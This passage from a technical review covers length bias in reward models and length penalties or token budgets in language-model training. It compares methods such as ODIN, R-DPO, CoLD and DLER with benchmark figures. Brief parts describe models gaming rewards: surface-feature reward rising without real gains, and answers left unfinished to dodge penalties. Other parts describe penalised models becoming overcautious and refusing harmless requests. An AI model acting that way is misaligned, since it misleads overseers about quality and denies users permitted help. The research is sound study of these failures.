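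The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although that was the lowest correlation among the methods compared. Surprisingly, the ordinary reward model had learned to score long answers higher even though preferred answers in the training set were shorter on average than rejected ones (about 623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Evidently, a reward model can learn this bias even when its training data have no overall preference for length.

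The differences were larger when Li and colleagues used the reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 62.8 before this training. The average rose to 66.2 with their corrected reward and fell to 61.4 with a fixed penalty of 0.001 times the answer's length. With a second starting model, the average rose from 55.7 to 59.3 under the learned correction and to 56.5 under the penalty.

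These averages favour the learned correction, but the first comparison depends heavily on a few tests. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9, which accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in the nine-test average. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, the fixed penalty scored 78.9 and the learned correction 62.0. The researchers tried only one penalty rate, and another might have done better. On another benchmark, the learned correction shortened the model's answers by about a tenth, from 754 tokens to 679.

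### Length terms in DPO and in judges

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the variant R-DPO puts the length penalty into the loss itself. Park, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn proposed it in 2024. With a charge of $\lambda$ per token, the loss for each preference pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \lambda\,[\,n(y_w) - n(y_l)\,]\Big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\hat r$ DPO's implicit reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The plus sign can look like a mistake, but it has the right effect. When the preferred answer is longer, the length term already explains part of the preference, and the model has less left to learn from the pair.

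With $\lambda$ at 0.01 and a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer, the length term equals 1. At the start of training, the loss then gives the preference a probability of 73%, and the pair's gradient has a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

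R-DPO learns from preference data, but it treats length more like a fixed penalty than a learned correction, because a person chooses $\lambda$ and the method does not estimate how strongly the raters favoured length. Li and colleagues compared it with their own debiasing term, again on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary DPO produced answers of 701 tokens, R-DPO 691, and their method 685. Win rates against the model before DPO were 44.1%, 46.6% and 49.1% respectively, so none of the three beat the model they started from.

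Measuring success is difficult if the judge favours long answers too. AlpacaEval asks an AI judge to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{n_m - n_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

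Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in quality between model $m$ and baseline $b$. The middle term is the effect of the difference in length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and the tanh function makes the effect level off for large differences. The last term allows an instruction to be harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the regression, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. If two models are equally good but one always writes $s$ tokens more, then with $\phi$ at 0.6 the wordier model wins 61% of comparisons before the adjustment and 50% after it.

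This method suits a leaderboard better than training because the regression requires knowing which model wrote each answer and which instruction it was answering. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* gives this requirement as the reason the method can't serve as a general correction to rewards. Fein and colleagues add that the adjustment pools all instructions, so it may not hold for a new prompt where length has a different effect.

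AI judges still seem to need adjustment for length. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, law and medicine. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred a wordy earlier version of their model to a more concise and logically tighter one 69% of the time. It also preferred its own longer explanations to the trained model's 95% of the time. Bao and colleagues attribute both results to verbosity bias, but in the second case the judge was rating its own explanations, which may also have been better. They checked the explanations with a separate model that tests whether the text logically implies the correct answer. They left out the length penalty when they mixed subjects, because typical lengths differed too much for a single penalty rate to work.

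### A fixed penalty and a learned estimator in the same test

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches comes from mathematics. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, worked with process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. They found that these models gave higher scores to steps that someone had merely padded. Their correction combines a fixed penalty with a learned estimate of verbosity:

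$$R^*(x) = s(x)\,\big(R(x) - c\big) - \lambda\, n(x).$$

$R$ is the original score for a step, between 0 and 1, and $s$, also between 0 and 1, comes from a second network trained to track length. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the learned part, and $\lambda$ is an ordinary penalty per token. The settings that worked best on solutions from Llama 3 70B were $c = 1.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. Suppose two steps both have an original score of 0.9. With these settings, a concise step with 40 tokens and $s = 0.3$ gets a corrected score of −0.064, while a padded step with 100 tokens and $s = 0.4$ gets −0.090, so the concise step ranks higher.

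The formula also multiplies the original score by the bias estimate, so it does more than subtract bias. With $c$ at 1.1, the bracket is always negative, so signs of verbosity always lower the result. For solutions from another model, the best value of $c$ was 0.7. A higher $s$ then raises the corrected score of any step that originally scored above 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with removing a reward for length.

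To test each part, the researchers had the reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Eight were ordinary solutions from Llama 3 70B, and eight were padded copies, made by repeating each step or having another model rewrite it at greater length. The results are averages over two sets of mathematics problems.

| Correction | Accuracy | Average tokens in the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
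| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Fixed penalty only | 58.2% | 398 |
| Separately trained estimator only | 58.2% | 414 |
| Fixed penalty and separately trained estimator | 60.1% | 315 |
| Estimator trained jointly with the reward model | 60.7% | 366 |
| Fixed penalty and jointly trained estimator | 61.5% | 258 |

The penalty and the separately trained estimator tied on accuracy, and the solutions chosen with the penalty were slightly shorter. The paper gives the penalty's accuracy on one of the problem sets as both 43.2% and 44.8%, and the table's average matches the higher figure. With solutions from two smaller models, the two corrections were again within 0.2 points of each other on accuracy, and the solutions chosen with the penalty were again shorter. Neither correction improved accuracy much on its own.

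The estimator and the penalty worked better together than either did alone. Zheng and colleagues argue that the estimator detects wordy phrasing, while the penalty is a reliable check on very long steps, where the estimator may be wrong. Joint training improved results further, but it also changed the reward model, so that gain does not come from the estimator alone.

The penalty worked well only at a low rate. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 per token in the full system cut accuracy from 61.5% to 53.7% and shortened the chosen solutions from 258 tokens to 200. Half the candidates in this test were padded copies, which makes the test unusually favourable to any rule against length. When the researchers separately trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the full correction made its solutions shorter and more accurate than the uncorrected reward did. They didn't test a fixed penalty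 alone in that experiment.

### Whether preference data can tell padding from detail

Most of these methods rely on the split between quality and length bias, $R = R^* + b(n)$, but preference data alone cannot determine where one ends and the other begins. For any function $g$ of length,

$$R = \big[R^* + g(n)\big] + \big[b(n) - g(n)\big],$$

and this second division predicts exactly the same picks as the first. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Some raters choose a longer answer because it looks thorough, and others because it contains a detail they need, but a record of their choices looks the same. Collecting more choices of the same kind does not help. *ODIN* cites a related theorem, which holds that a model cannot learn to separate hidden factors without supervision unless its designers make assumptions about the model and the data.

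The assumptions do much of the work in these methods. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* assumes that, on average, answers of any two lengths are equally good:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(y_1) - R^*(y_2) \mid n_1, n_2\big] = 0.$$

ODIN requires the quality score to be uncorrelated with length, and Li and colleagues penalise any information in the score about which answer is longer. All three methods can remove credit for real quality when longer answers tend to be better. In the worked subtraction, the typical score at A's length was 0.9 higher than at B's. If 0.5 of that gap came from better content, only 0.4 was bias, so A should have stayed 0.1 ahead, but subtracting the full 0.9 put B ahead.

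Differences between prompts can also distort a correction. Fein and colleagues applied the fitted curve to AlpacaEval prompts, and the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics, the correction made several reward models score longer answers higher, which they had barely done before. Harder questions probably produce longer answers with lower scores, so the curve fitted to all the questions together slopes downwards, and subtracting it adds a bonus for length on every question.

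The best reply to the objection is an experiment that changes the length of an answer but keeps its content the same, as Fein and colleagues and the CoLD researchers did with their padded solutions. If both versions are equally correct, a reward meant to measure correctness should score them equally, and any gap is bias. The comparison provides information that ordinary preference data lack, at least for the kinds of padding the researchers create.

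However, whether two answers have the same content depends on the reader. Fein and colleagues made their padded answers by asking a model to explain each step thoroughly and add context. They judged content by correctness alone, but a struggling pupil might find the added explanation useful. The open-ended prompts in AlpacaEval had no correct answer to hold fixed, so they defined the direction for verbosity by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. The longest answers may also have been the most complete, so this direction may not separate verbosity from useful content.

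CoLD's estimator has a similar problem. Ideally it would learn from a step stripped of its meaning but unchanged in length, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that no such step exists. They approximate one by randomly altering the tokens that the estimator reads. When they left out this noise, accuracy on one set of problems fell from 49.2% to 47.2%. They attribute the drop to the estimator picking up the meaning of the steps as well as their length.

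A correction can still be useful without being exact, provided outside evidence shows that it hasn't removed too much. ODIN lost less than a point of accuracy in predicting human picks, which suggests that length carried little information of its own. But those picks may contain the same bias, so they are a weak check. Problems with known answers are a better one. When reward models chose among 64 solutions to each school mathematics problem, nulling raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. This result is reassuring for mathematics, but it is weak evidence about advice or essays, where no answer key can show whether an extra paragraph was needed. Fein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

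A developer who is unsure of the estimated bias can remove only part of it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* shows that multiplying the fitted curve by a constant smoothly adjusts the strength of the correction. In the worked example, the right constant would be about 0.44, since 0.4 of the 0.9 gap was bias. The developer can't get that number from the preference data and has to set it by hand or find it by experiment, as with the rate of a fixed penalty.

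## Side effects of penalising length

Fully removing the reward for length can still make a model worse, because training will then increase other features the reward favours, including unwanted ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this displacement "reward bias substitution" and tested for it after a length penalty.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

A reward model compresses many qualities into one score. Wang and colleagues argue that this score reflects only the easily measured ones, such as length and deferential formatting. Reward models also tend to favour confident wording and agreement with the user.

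The length of a model's answers is correlated with their confidence and flattery. A model that is unsure often adds qualifications, so its longer answers can be its less confident ones. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which the writer asked if they had behaved badly and other users thought they had. Answers that endorsed the writer's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post, though the researchers found no reliable link with length when they used the models' separate one-word verdicts instead. A rule against length could therefore unintentionally favour confident or flattering answers.

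Zhiheng Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in image recognition in 2023. When they trained a model to ignore one misleading cue, it relied more on another.

### Outcomes that a fixed test set cannot separate

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether true quality rises and whether any other unwanted feature changes. In a successful correction, quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes. In contaminated success, quality rises but another unwanted feature also changes. In substitution, another unwanted feature changes and quality falls or stays the same. In overcorrection, quality falls without any such change, because the correction was too strong or removed useful content along with the padding.

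Developers often check a correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can reliably tell the four outcomes apart, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

Their proof uses a simple reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length from the sum. In the test set the three features are uncorrelated, so the correction appears to work perfectly. The starting model's own answers may be different. If $\rho_{nc}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, and $\rho_{nq}$ the correlation between length and quality, then removing length changes the trained model's averages by

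$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{nc}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{nq}}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward for length also promotes whatever tends to accompany length. If long answers are usually hedged, that reward had been holding confidence down, and confidence rises once it is gone. The table adapts the four cases in the proof, with $\beta$ at 1.

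| Longer answers from the starting model | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (−0.5), equally confident | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| Worse (−0.5), less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| Slightly better (0.1), less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| Better (0.5), equally confident | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so the developer would see identical test scores.

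The theorem shows that good test scores can hide a failure, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, a developer can weight each one by $e^{R/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained model will write. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart more dependably by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. The developer must be able to measure true quality and know which other features to watch.

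### A length penalty on a small model

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in practice. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four models at each penalty level, with different random seeds.

The researchers tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and on TriviaQA, where the models had to give an answer and state the probability that it was right. They also expressed doubt about the models' answers to see how often a model would abandon a correct one.

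| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned under doubt | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

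RLHF without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, the changes in length, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy were statistically significant. With 4 points, the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or near the edge of significance. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

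The models did not clearly become more likely to give in to the user, even though flattery was linked to short answers in the Reddit data. When two features are correlated, penalising one can change the other, but the correlation alone does not determine which features will change.

Accuracy fell faster as responses got shorter. Shortening them by 16 tokens lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points, and removing another 18 tokens lowered it by a further 11. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found the same pattern in reasoning models, where a larger penalty reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Early in training, a model's shorter attempts were more often correct, but this advantage weakened as training continued. The penalty seems to have removed redundant reasoning first and necessary reasoning later.

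### What happens when hedges disappear

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty worked partly by discouraging hedges. Other researchers have found that reward models score the same answer higher when it comes with higher stated confidence, and sometimes rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Human raters also tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. Under the strongest penalty, a 15-token hedge loses 1.2 points for its length, and the reward model may also deduct points for the uncertainty it expresses. The model can avoid both deductions by leaving the hedge out, whether or not it can answer correctly.

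Readers lose some information when a model drops its hedges, though perhaps not much. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so a hedge was a useful warning. But models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, and they also hedged 11.1% of their right ones.

Dropping hedges explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the fall in accuracy, because deleting "I think" does not make a right answer wrong. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points. Lamparth and colleagues did not establish why the models became less accurate. More refusals would also lower accuracy, and they did not count refusals, but they think a rise is unlikely.

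The paper classified the result as substitution rather than overcorrection only because confidence rose by four points. It did not test whether confidence had more influence on the reward after training, which would have strengthened its case. The penalised model was worse for users under either description.

The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It also penalised length at a fixed rate, which may have removed more than the bias. A learned correction might do less harm.

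Miao and colleagues (2025) reported a different side effect after training three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models with a fixed length penalty. An AI judge's preference for the penalised model still declined late in training, apparently because the model had become overcautious and refused too much. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised models refused.

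A heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit the side effects of penalising length. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), on a language model for corporate use, combined a length penalty with a tenfold increase in the drift penalty. Without that increase, quality stopped improving while the reward kept rising, and the model got worse in other domains.

### Shorter sentences that are harder to read

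A length penalty can also replace the effort of reading long text with the effort of reading dense text. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) fine-tuned a language model under a length penalty. The model learned to choose the shorter of two ways to express the same meaning, even where this made its language less like a person's. The preference spread to constructions that had not appeared in the training task.

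English has many ways to save a word or two that can make a sentence harder to follow. A writer can drop "that" from "the house that the contractors built", stack several nouns in a row, or use a noun as a verb. Twitter users shortened their sentences in similar ways under the 140-character limit, and the codes in Pi-Net's brief were an extreme case.

Clark and colleagues also examined nine recent models from the Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi families. All nine used more rare word combinations than people do, and more often paired a lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one. Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is both the limited size of a model's context window and training on mathematics and code, which rewards correct results whether or not the text is clear. Their fine-tuning experiment shows that pressure on length can produce such effects, but not that it did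 so in these commercial models. If they are right about the context window, a hard limit contributed to the problem.

### Two learned corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two of the learned corrections from the previous section, the fitted curve and nulling. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, all written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval prompts, the fitted curve almost removed the correlation between score and length across all prompts, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt, which affects the choice of best answer. The results varied widely between reward models.

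The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen before it, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Original correlation | With the curve | With nulling | Win rate, curve | Win rate, nulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
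| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With the curve, all three Skywork models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. In two of them, the new bias was stronger than the old one. The AllenAI model already favoured shorter answers, and the curve strengthened that bias. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the answers it chose fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

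Nulling brought every correlation in the table closer to zero and improved the choices made by four of the five reward models. On school mathematics, however, almost all of its average gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Several of the researchers had developed nulling, and they ran the rival method at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate can still depend on length, so small differences from 50% may not reflect quality. The re-test shows that a correction can look successful and still fail, but it does not show that the bias moved to another feature, because the researchers did not measure confidence or flattery in the chosen answers.

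*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives clearer evidence that correcting length bias can create another bias. It reduced a reward model's length bias by giving some training pairs more weight and others less. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on test pairs where the worse answer had the more appealing length or style. But in the part of the test that checks for needless refusals, accuracy fell by about 44 points on pairs where length and style favoured the better answer. The method had given less weight to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model learned to prefer refusals over helpful answers to harmless requests. A version with more detailed targets gained only 10.2 points but treated length less indiscriminately.

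*BiasReducer* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used GRPO to train two small models, including the Llama model that Lamparth and colleagues had penalised, using a reward model with and without a learned correction. The correction reduced verbosity and sycophancy while preserving answer quality. Shorter answers therefore need not be more sycophantic, although these measures do not cover stated confidence.

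### Whether a budget would avoid the problem

Lamparth and colleagues did not compare their penalty with a hard budget, but they stopped every answer at 256 tokens during training. Models trained without the penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence under this limit. However, their answers were slightly longer on average than the starting model's, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of a budget tight enough to shorten answers.

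In theory, a budget should limit displacement to prompts where the limit binds, because a hedge incurs no penalty when the answer fits with room to spare. On those prompts, a hedge takes up space that could go to text the reward model scores higher, so training should push the model to drop it, as it would under a length penalty.

A budget also leaves the reward for length in place below the limit. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features, chiefly length. The average answer grew by 87 words, and many answers reached the token limit. The reward for surface features rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of true performance stayed near zero.

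A budget with a soft edge can also shorten text far more than its threshold requires. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on reasoning began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward beyond 16,000. Average reasoning fell from 10,481 tokens to 4,012, and the model's score on a test of learning from supplied documents dropped from 24.60 to 20.91. The final answers also became about a third shorter, although the penalty targeted the reasoning. *MedPsy* (2026), on small medical models, offers a partial explanation. The penalty discourages the longest attempts, which can lower the average length even when it is already well below the threshold.

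Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, studied confident mistakes under a hard budget. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model about 4,000 tokens for each competition mathematics problem. Left alone, the model usually ran out of tokens before answering, and it answered 7.6% of the problems correctly and 0.4% incorrectly. When the researchers cut its reasoning short to leave room for an answer, it answered 28.6% correctly and 10.6% incorrectly. The share of its answers that were wrong therefore rose from 5% to 27%.

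Training under the budget, with a reward only for correct answers, raised accuracy by 4 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. It did not teach the model when to withhold an answer. The trained 8-billion-parameter model still answered 30.3% of a harder set of problems incorrectly. Chen and Li reduced this to 5.8% with a separate filter that withheld answers whose text contained many tokens the model had assigned a low probability.

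When training penalises wrong answers, the model can avoid the penalty by not finishing its answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an unfinished answer earns zero. On a problem where fewer than half of its finished answers are right, the model scores higher on average by using up its budget without answering. In Chen and Li's experiments, this kind of penalty led to more unfinished answers, fewer correct ones and longer attempts.

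None of these experiments compares stated confidence under a budget and a penalty that produce the same average length. The argument for a budget, that it does not penalise hedges in responses under the limit, therefore remains theoretical.

### What to measure besides length

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by examining the answers a model produces as a result of it. Ideally, developers would train one model with the correction and one without. A test that takes less compute is to use the original and corrected reward models to select from many answers to the same prompts. In either case, developers should measure at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and preferably also hedging and formatting. Based on the other experiments, refusals and readability may also be worth measuring.

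The measure of quality should not depend on the reward model, and one test may not be enough. If Lamparth and colleagues had used only MMLU, their penalty would have seemed harmless.

They also recommend several checks on the correction itself:

- Measure the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, because a figure for all prompts together can hide a reversal.
- Compare the spread of scores before and after the correction. If it halves every score, the ranking of answers stays the same, but training behaves as if the penalty for drift had doubled.
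- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
- Estimate the correction from more than one source of preferences, such as human raters and AI judges.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful content.

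Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough to establish success by their standard. Quality fell in at least one setting in five works, though the evidence for two came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Twelve others reported better quality but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in those answers.

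This standard is demanding, and a correction that lacks the evidence to meet it may still have worked. ODIN, for example, is among the twelve that improved quality. Even a work that passed every check could rule out displacement only onto the features it measured.

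## Hard token limits during training

Researchers have mostly used hard budgets to try to shorten mathematical reasoning without losing correct answers. Early attempts shortened it a great deal but reduced accuracy on hard problems. Later work traced much of that loss to the training method, so some earlier comparisons between limits and penalties may have measured the effects of the training method rather than of the limits themselves.

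### Cutting answers off

In truncation training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the system stops each one at $B$ tokens. A checker then looks for a final answer in the text written so far. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used the reward

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } B \text{ tokens of } y \text{ contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

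Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the model makes four attempts at a problem. An attempt cut off at the limit earns no more than a wrong answer. GRPO then compares the rewards of the four attempts.

| Attempt | Tokens needed | Final answer | Advantage without the limit | Reward with the limit | Advantage with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | Right | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3,800 | Right | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
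| C | 5,200 | Right | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3,000 | Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

Training would make attempt C more probable without the limit, but with the limit it discourages all 4,000 of C's tokens, including any sound steps. A and B have the same advantage, so the limit itself doesn't favor the shorter one. If the loss also divides by answer length, as in GRPO's original formula, training reinforces each token of A somewhat more strongly than each token of B.

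If all four attempts needed more than 4,000 tokens, every reward and advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the problem, not even to write less. The model therefore learns to be brief only from problems where some attempts already fit within the limit.

### Accuracy lost under tight limits

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried three limits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1. The averages in the table cover four sets of competition problems. These include AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems in each test set, and the easier MATH-500.

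| Limit in training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% | 81.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% | 80.9% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% | 77.7% |

The loosest limit removed 71% of the tokens and lowered scores by 1.6 points. The tightest limit lowered scores by 7.5 points on average and reduced the model's AIME score by a third. More than 75% of the original model's AIME answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its MATH-500 answers, so a single limit mainly affected the problems that needed longer answers.

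To make the change less abrupt, Hou and colleagues tightened the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the average answer from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. Going straight to 2,000 produced longer answers, averaging 4,650 tokens, with 56.9% accuracy.

Two other models lost accuracy when roughly half their tokens were removed: DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from 65.7% to 63.2%, and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ fell from 85.6% to 82.4%. Unlike the first model, both had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so ordinary gains from training may have hidden the accuracy lost to the limit in the first model. The researchers also accepted some loss deliberately, because at each stage they kept the shortest version of the model that lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy on earlier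 AIME problems.

A token limit used only in training does not cap the model's output afterward. Hou and colleagues finished training a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a limit of 2,000 tokens. When they allowed it 32,768 tokens at test time, it averaged 5,631 on AIME, still much less than before the training. A developer who needs a guaranteed maximum therefore has to enforce it in use as well.

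### Three repairs to the training method

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued that the training algorithm had caused most of the lost accuracy. The team, mainly from NVIDIA, trained DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled models on 40,000 competition problems, sampling 16 answers per problem and limiting each to 4,000 tokens. They found three faults and changed one part of the training to fix each.

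The first fault was noise, because a tight limit gives many right answers a reward of zero, which makes rewards vary more within a group. The average measured variance rose from 0.29 under a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 under a limit of 4,000. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which it estimates from only 16 attempts. A success gets an advantage of 1 if eight of the 16 attempts succeed but 3.9 if it is the only one, so a lucky guess can count almost four times as much as an ordinary success.

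DLER still subtracts the group's average reward, but divides by the spread across the whole batch of 512 problems. If that spread is 0.4, the lone success gets 2.3 and each of the eight successes gets 1.25. In the team's test, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with the new divisor it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar length. This comparison is better evidence than the paper's proof that noisier rewards make GRPO's estimates more biased. The proof needs one factor to grow with the variance, but by the paper's own formula that factor shrinks.

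The second fault was a loss of variety. As a safeguard, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value, so a token that starts at 1% can gain very little in one update. Only about 1% of tokens hit this ceiling, but they were mostly words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which open a new line of reasoning. With these words held back, the model's answers became too alike for training to find better ones. DLER raises the ceiling to 1.28, as DAPO had done, and variety recovered after an initial drop.

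The third fault was that many problems taught the model nothing. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 scored one on about 40% of them. DLER discards both kinds and draws new problems until the batch is full, another idea from DAPO. Before this change, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Afterwards, they shortened quickly and then grew again to use the budget. Liu, Dong and colleagues think the easy problems had led the model to answer too briefly, although problems on which every answer scores the same have no direct effect on the model.

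With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model kept or improved its accuracy on all five tests.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.2% | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME-24 | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9% | 84.4% | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.9% | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2% | 60.5% | 8,837 | 2,592 |
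| Average length | | | 7,747 | 2,405 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests while the average length of its responses fell by 77%. A hard limit can therefore work well, even at about the size that led to a 7.5-point drop for Liu, Zhou and colleagues.

The limit may still have reduced accuracy. The table compares the trained model with the model before training, and more training on mathematics would probably have raised accuracy anyway. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO and no length penalty. The model's AIME-24 score rose from 49.6% to 55.0%, and its answers became only 7% shorter. DLER's gain of 0.2 points may therefore be smaller than the gain from similar training under a looser limit.

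The shorter model also did worse when it could try a problem several times. With 16 attempts at each AIME-24 problem, the original model solved 83.3% at least once and the DLER model 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, but Liu, Dong and colleagues stress that these took 85 seconds per problem, while the original model's 16 took 221. The DLER model would therefore be better when time is short, provided there is a way to recognise a right answer among the 256. Nohara and colleagues also found that repeated sampling favours longer reasoning.

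With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the recipe cut the average answer length of a stronger starting model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, by 54%. The model's AIME-24 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, though its scores on three other tests improved slightly. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the public training problems, which they say were too easy for this model. They recovered the loss without further training by taking the largest quarter of the changes to the model's weights, scaling them to 70% and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its answers were still 46% shorter than the original's.

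### What the shorter reasoning leaves out

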